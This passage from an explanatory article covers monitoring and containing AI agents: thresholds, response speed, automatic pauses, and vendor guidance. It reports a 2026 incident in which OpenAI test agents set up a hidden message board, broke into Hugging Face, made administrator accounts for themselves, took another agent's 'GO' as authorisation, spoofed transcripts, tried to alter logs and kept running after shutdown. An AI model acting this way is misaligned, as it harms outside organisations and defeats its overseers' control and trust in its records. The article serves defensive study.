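A learned threshold comes from the agent's own history and adjusts as its work changes. AWS claims that learned thresholds produce fewer false positives than fixed ones, but gives no figures. Learned thresholds are probably better at catching gradual changes, such as an agent passing a slowly rising share of its cases to people without crossing a fixed limit.

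The support agent can use both. A session of 36 records scores 3 on the logarithmic scale described earlier, which could send it to an analyst for review. A session of 100 records scores 4.7, and a fixed limit at that score could stop it. If scores followed a bell curve, harmless sessions would reach this limit only about once in ten years. Real traffic doesn't follow the curve exactly, so before switching the limit on, the company should check how many sessions from the past few months it would have stopped.

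Decoy alerts don't require a history of the agent's behaviour, because an agent should never read a decoy. First-use alerts require that history unless the company writes a list of approved tools and destinations. A support agent's list might have ten entries, but a list would be useless for a web search agent that could contact hundreds of new sites a day.

### Forty minutes

The support agent's 40-minute bulk read runs at 20 records a second. Until the table runs out, the number of records lost is

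records lost = speed × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

| What happens | Time since the read began | Records already read |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 100 records per session stops it | 5 seconds | 100 |
| An analyst stops it quickly | 5 minutes | 6,000 |
| An analyst stops it after some investigation | 30 minutes | 36,000 |
| The read finishes | 40 minutes | 48,000 |
| A detector like Salesforce's in March reports it | 12 to 24 hours | 48,000 |

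The last detector can only record the loss, but its alert still lets the company find out which customers to tell and stop the agent before it reads another table.

The limit works only if software outside the agent enforces it, because the language model may ignore a limit written in its instructions or follow a planted instruction instead. The software also has to count records before delivering them. If records arrive in pages of 200 and the software counts each page after delivery, the agent gets 200 records before the limit of 100 takes effect. If the agent asks for the whole table in one query, the database has to cut the result short.

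The company still needs its weekly limit on the number of different customers, because 480 sessions of 100 records each would cover the whole table without exceeding a per-session limit.

Simple counts and comparisons can run during a session, but checks that need weeks of data or a careful reading of the trace have to run later.

| During the session | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| Count records and refused requests | Count different records over 30 days |
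| Compare the counts with limits | Recalculate the limits |
| Hold unfamiliar transfers | Compare the agent with others that do the same job |
| Stop the session at a decoy | Work out the cause from the trace |

*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* describes Salesforce's plan to score sessions while they are running. Its detector would still calculate baselines in advance, but would keep them in fast storage so that it could use them during a session. Calculating an agent's baseline can take all night, as long as comparing a new session with it takes a fraction of a second.

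### Five responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What it does to the support agent | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The database returns one record a second | Ordinary sessions take a few seconds longer |
| Ask a person | One action waits for approval | One customer waits |
| Pause the session | The session stops but keeps its memory | One customer needs a support worker |
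| Revoke the token | The database refuses every request that uses the token | Every session that shares the token stops |
| Disable the agent | The agent can't sign in anywhere | About eight customers an hour need a support worker |

Slowing the agent to one record a second would stretch the bulk read from 40 minutes to more than 13 hours, while an ordinary session with six records would hardly change. But this only delays the bulk read, and the agent would still read 14,400 records during a four-hour investigation.

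Asking a person works best when that person knows the task and can see what the agent is about to do. For the product recall, the manager who asked for the list can confirm it in seconds. But if someone has stolen her account, the question goes to the thief, so a large export should need approval from somebody else.

The right response also depends on the cause. Pausing the agent's session does not stop a thief who uses the agent's token from another computer, but revoking the token stops both the thief and the agent. If the cause is a faulty setting, the agent may sign in again, get a new token and carry on reading, so the company has to disable the agent or correct the setting. Nobody knows the cause when the alert fires, so it makes sense to stop the reading first, by blocking the token at the database if necessary, and choose a lasting remedy afterwards.

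AWS recommends containing an agent in three steps. Software first saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then blocks the agent's permissions but keeps its identity for the investigation. Finally, it notifies any programs that depend on the agent. AWS also warns against stopping the agent's program without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart it with the same access.

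Saving the copy first protects the evidence, but the agent may keep working in the meantime. During the bulk read, a 30-second copy would give it time to read another 600 records. Pausing the session before making the copy prevents this.

### When should software act without asking?

Automatic containment is the only kind fast enough for a 40-minute theft at three in the morning. It will also stop some legitimate work.

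The detector in the base-rate example raised 1.8 true alarms and 200 false ones a day across 200,000 sessions, or about 111 false alarms for each true one. If every alarm pauses a session, and each wrong pause takes ten minutes of a support worker's time, the company uses 18.5 hours of staff time for each harmful session it stops. The theft of a customer table would cost the company far more than those hours, so automatic pauses could be worthwhile even with a precision below 1%.

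If each of the company's agents runs 200 sessions a day, it has 1,000 agents. If every alert disabled an agent, 200 false alarms could disable a fifth of them every day. Disabling an agent may prevent little more harm than pausing it, because the pause has already stopped the reading. A company can therefore automate the milder responses with a fairly poor detector, but should keep the severe ones for alerts that are rarely wrong, such as an unexplained decoy read.

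According to Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, a Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks any agent whose risk level is high. A company can add its own policy to block medium-risk agents too. In March 2026, risk level was the only condition such a policy could use, so a company couldn't, for example, block an agent only at night or only above a certain number of reads. Agents that have their own user-like accounts, with mailboxes and shared documents, need a separate policy, and a company that overlooks this leaves those agents unprotected.

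Microsoft's policy checks an agent's risk level whenever the agent requests a token. If the database accepts an existing token until it expires, an agent with a one-hour token can finish the whole bulk read, even if its risk level rises to high in the first minute. The level would probably rise much later, since Microsoft's detections for agents run after the sign-in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials. With a five-minute token, the agent would have to pass the check again after at most 6,000 records.

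Microsoft rates the policy's effect on users as low because it blocks only agents that behave anomalously, and says legitimate agents are unaffected. It publishes no false-positive rate to support this, and legitimate agents do sometimes behave anomalously. Microsoft sensibly advises starting in report-only mode, which records the agents the policy would block but doesn't block them, so an administrator can count the false positives before turning on blocking.

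Salesforce planned to go further and have software respond without involving analysts. Once a session crossed a threshold the speakers called "statistically impossible", the software would end the session, revoke the token or lock down the agent. Salesforce was more cautious about timing, though, and would release this to customers only after the detector had passed a planned exercise in which the company's own testers attack agents.

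That exercise might not show how much legitimate work the automation would stop, so Salesforce would also need to run it on ordinary traffic in something like Microsoft's report-only mode. Even a very high score doesn't prove that the activity is malicious, because a product recall can score as high as a theft.

Hunt, the product chief of the security vendor Securonix, also says that a deviation may be a legitimate change in how people use an agent. He wants human approval to remain available for actions with serious consequences. AWS instead sorts anomalies by type, sending performance problems to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review, and anything relevant to security to immediate escalation. This is sensible once someone knows the type, but a bulk read could at first belong to any of the three. A company would do better to base its first response on how much damage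 the agent could do in the next few minutes.

Attackers can also abuse automated responses. A customer who learned that ten refused requests disable the support agent could deliberately provoke ten refusals. This is another reason to pause single sessions where possible.

Containment is much easier to accept if the work can continue without the agent. AWS advises companies to keep fallback systems and staff for essential operations. Programs that depend on an agent can also include a circuit breaker, a rule that stops calling the agent when it is unavailable and sends the work elsewhere. The support agent's work, for example, could go to a queue that staff answer in the morning. AWS also recommends testing containment every quarter and requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return.

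### The break-in at Hugging Face

All but one of the alerts in the table concern a single agent. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant most of them to work alone, each in an isolated virtual computer.

The agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI service for installing software. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what happened next, on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives their main figures. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about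 700 took part in the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorts the company's security events, and that the correlation between several of them revealed the intrusion. SANS describes the early signs as low-confidence probes, each below the level at which staff would escalate it.

Tech Trenches' newsletter article *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the software connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face doesn't describe the failure, but its list of improvements fits this account. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, and a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

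On average, each agent did little. Tech Trenches reports about 17,600 recoverable actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of 25 for each of the 700 agents, or five a day. (This is rough, because some agents may have helped without touching Hugging Face's systems.) An alert on the number of records accessed per session might never have fired, because the agents also accessed little customer data. According to a statement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the hacking tests.

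Hugging Face then gave the log of more than 17,000 events to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that it ran on its own computers, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

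OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data was affected. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert on 19 July flagged unusual identity-related requests linked to the internal software service. The alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

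The two companies connected their investigations the next day. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside account. Shared details like these can link hundreds of short-lived identities that have no history.

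OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one of its teams had already seen an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought the software service down. The security team opened an incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board, but the people in charge didn't know the board existed. By 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A better anomaly score would not have helped much in May, because a person had already noticed the anomaly.

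### Alerts for a group of agents

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends learning which agents communicate, how often they normally message each other, and how often each pair produces errors. A new connection between two agents raises an alert. This suits agents that are supposed to cooperate. But OpenAI's agents communicated through a service built for something else, so a counter on the official messaging tool would have stayed at zero.

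A defender can instead look for behaviour that many agents share, such as writing to the same place, using the same credential or contacting the same new address. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contacting a new address in any given hour. If they act independently, five or more will contact new addresses in the same hour only about once every 11 days, and they will rarely choose the same one. Five agents contacting one new address within an hour is therefore strong evidence of a common cause.

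Many agents may contact the same address for a harmless reason. An update that gives every agent a new tool could send all 1,000 there within minutes, so the alerting system should check for recent updates before it pages anyone.

Stopping a group of agents takes more than revoking one token. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made for themselves. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found another copy running. It is now developing tools to halt all agents of one type, or all agents working on one task, at once.

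Approval can also fail when agents work in a group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation. Approvals therefore have to arrive through a channel that agents can't write to.

The agents' own records may also be unreliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the METR investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI found that models had tried to alter their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate tool-call records affected the logs its monitors read. These statements may concern different records. Either way, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with logs that the agent can't edit, such as the database's own.

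OpenAI has since set a time limit for human review of its most serious alerts. Its monitors check models' actions and the reasoning they write while working, and page staff at any hour when one of these alerts fires. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page. Pausing when in doubt seems right for a hacking test that can be repeated next week. For the support agent, a 30-minute wait would be long enough to lose 36,000 records, so its session would have to pause before staff review the alert.

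OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors existed in July but weren't running on these tests. OpenAI also improved their ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so its claim relies on hindsight. It doesn't say how many false alarms the monitors would have raised.
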